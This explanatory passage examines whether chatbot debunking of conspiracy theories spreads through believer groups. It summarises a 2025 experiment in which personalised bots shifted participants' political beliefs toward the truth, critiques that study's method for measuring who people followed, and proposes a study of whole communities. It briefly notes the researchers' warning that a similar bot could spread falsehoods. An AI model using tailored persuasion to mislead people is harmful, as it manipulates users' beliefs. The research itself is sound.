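After conversations in which a chatbot debunked their conspiracy theory, people said they were more willing to argue with fellow believers and to post against the theory. Unlike an outside fact-checker, a member who returns with doubts knows which evidence the others care about and can raise the subject where they will see it. The others may also already trust this member. One persuaded member could therefore expose hundreds of people to counterevidence they would never have asked a chatbot for.

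However, people also became more willing to ignore other believers, and members who ignore the others don't share their doubts with them. If members do speak up, the group may interpret their doubts through its existing frame. Lutz, Prochaska and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Information* that misleading material is often ambiguous and depends on an in-group that knows how to read it. A QAnon board that could explain away Flynn's denial could presumably do the same with an ordinary member's doubts. They also warn that some interventions may not work well outside experiments.

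*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an experiment on a group. In late 2024, 1,265 people took part in online sessions of 10 to 28 participants. They rated how much they believed true and false political statements about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation, and gave their reasons. In the control group, each person then saw three other participants' answers. In the other group, each person saw two participants' answers and a message from a bot that had been given the correct answer and tailored its argument to that person. Everyone could then revise their rating and choose three accounts to follow. The process ran for three rounds.

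People with a bot moved about 0.35 points towards the truth on the five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. About 70 percent followed the bot at least once. There was no back-and-forth conversation, and people could see others' opinions, so an accurate bot can evidently persuade people who are also hearing from others.

Proma and colleagues also conclude that the bot led people to follow more accurate humans, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. To compare the groups, they left out the most accurate account each person followed. For people who followed the bot, that account was usually the bot, while in the control group it was always a human. Suppose the available humans are 0, 2 and 4 points from the truth. A control participant who follows all three loses the best one, and the remaining two are off by an average of 3 points. A participant who follows the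 bot and two of those humans at random loses only the bot, and the two humans are off by an average of 2 points. The second participant seems to have chosen more accurate people, even though the choice was random. The reported gap was about half a point (1.55 compared with 2.02), and this method could have produced much of it.

The participants were also strangers with no shared theory to defend, and nobody risked losing friends by agreeing with the bot. The researchers warn that someone could plausibly use a similar bot to spread falsehoods.

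No published experiment appears to have had some members of an existing conspiracy community talk to a chatbot and then measured the whole community's posts and beliefs. Such a study would have to follow the members who never spoke to the chatbot, because only they could show whether one person's doubts or transcript had spread.
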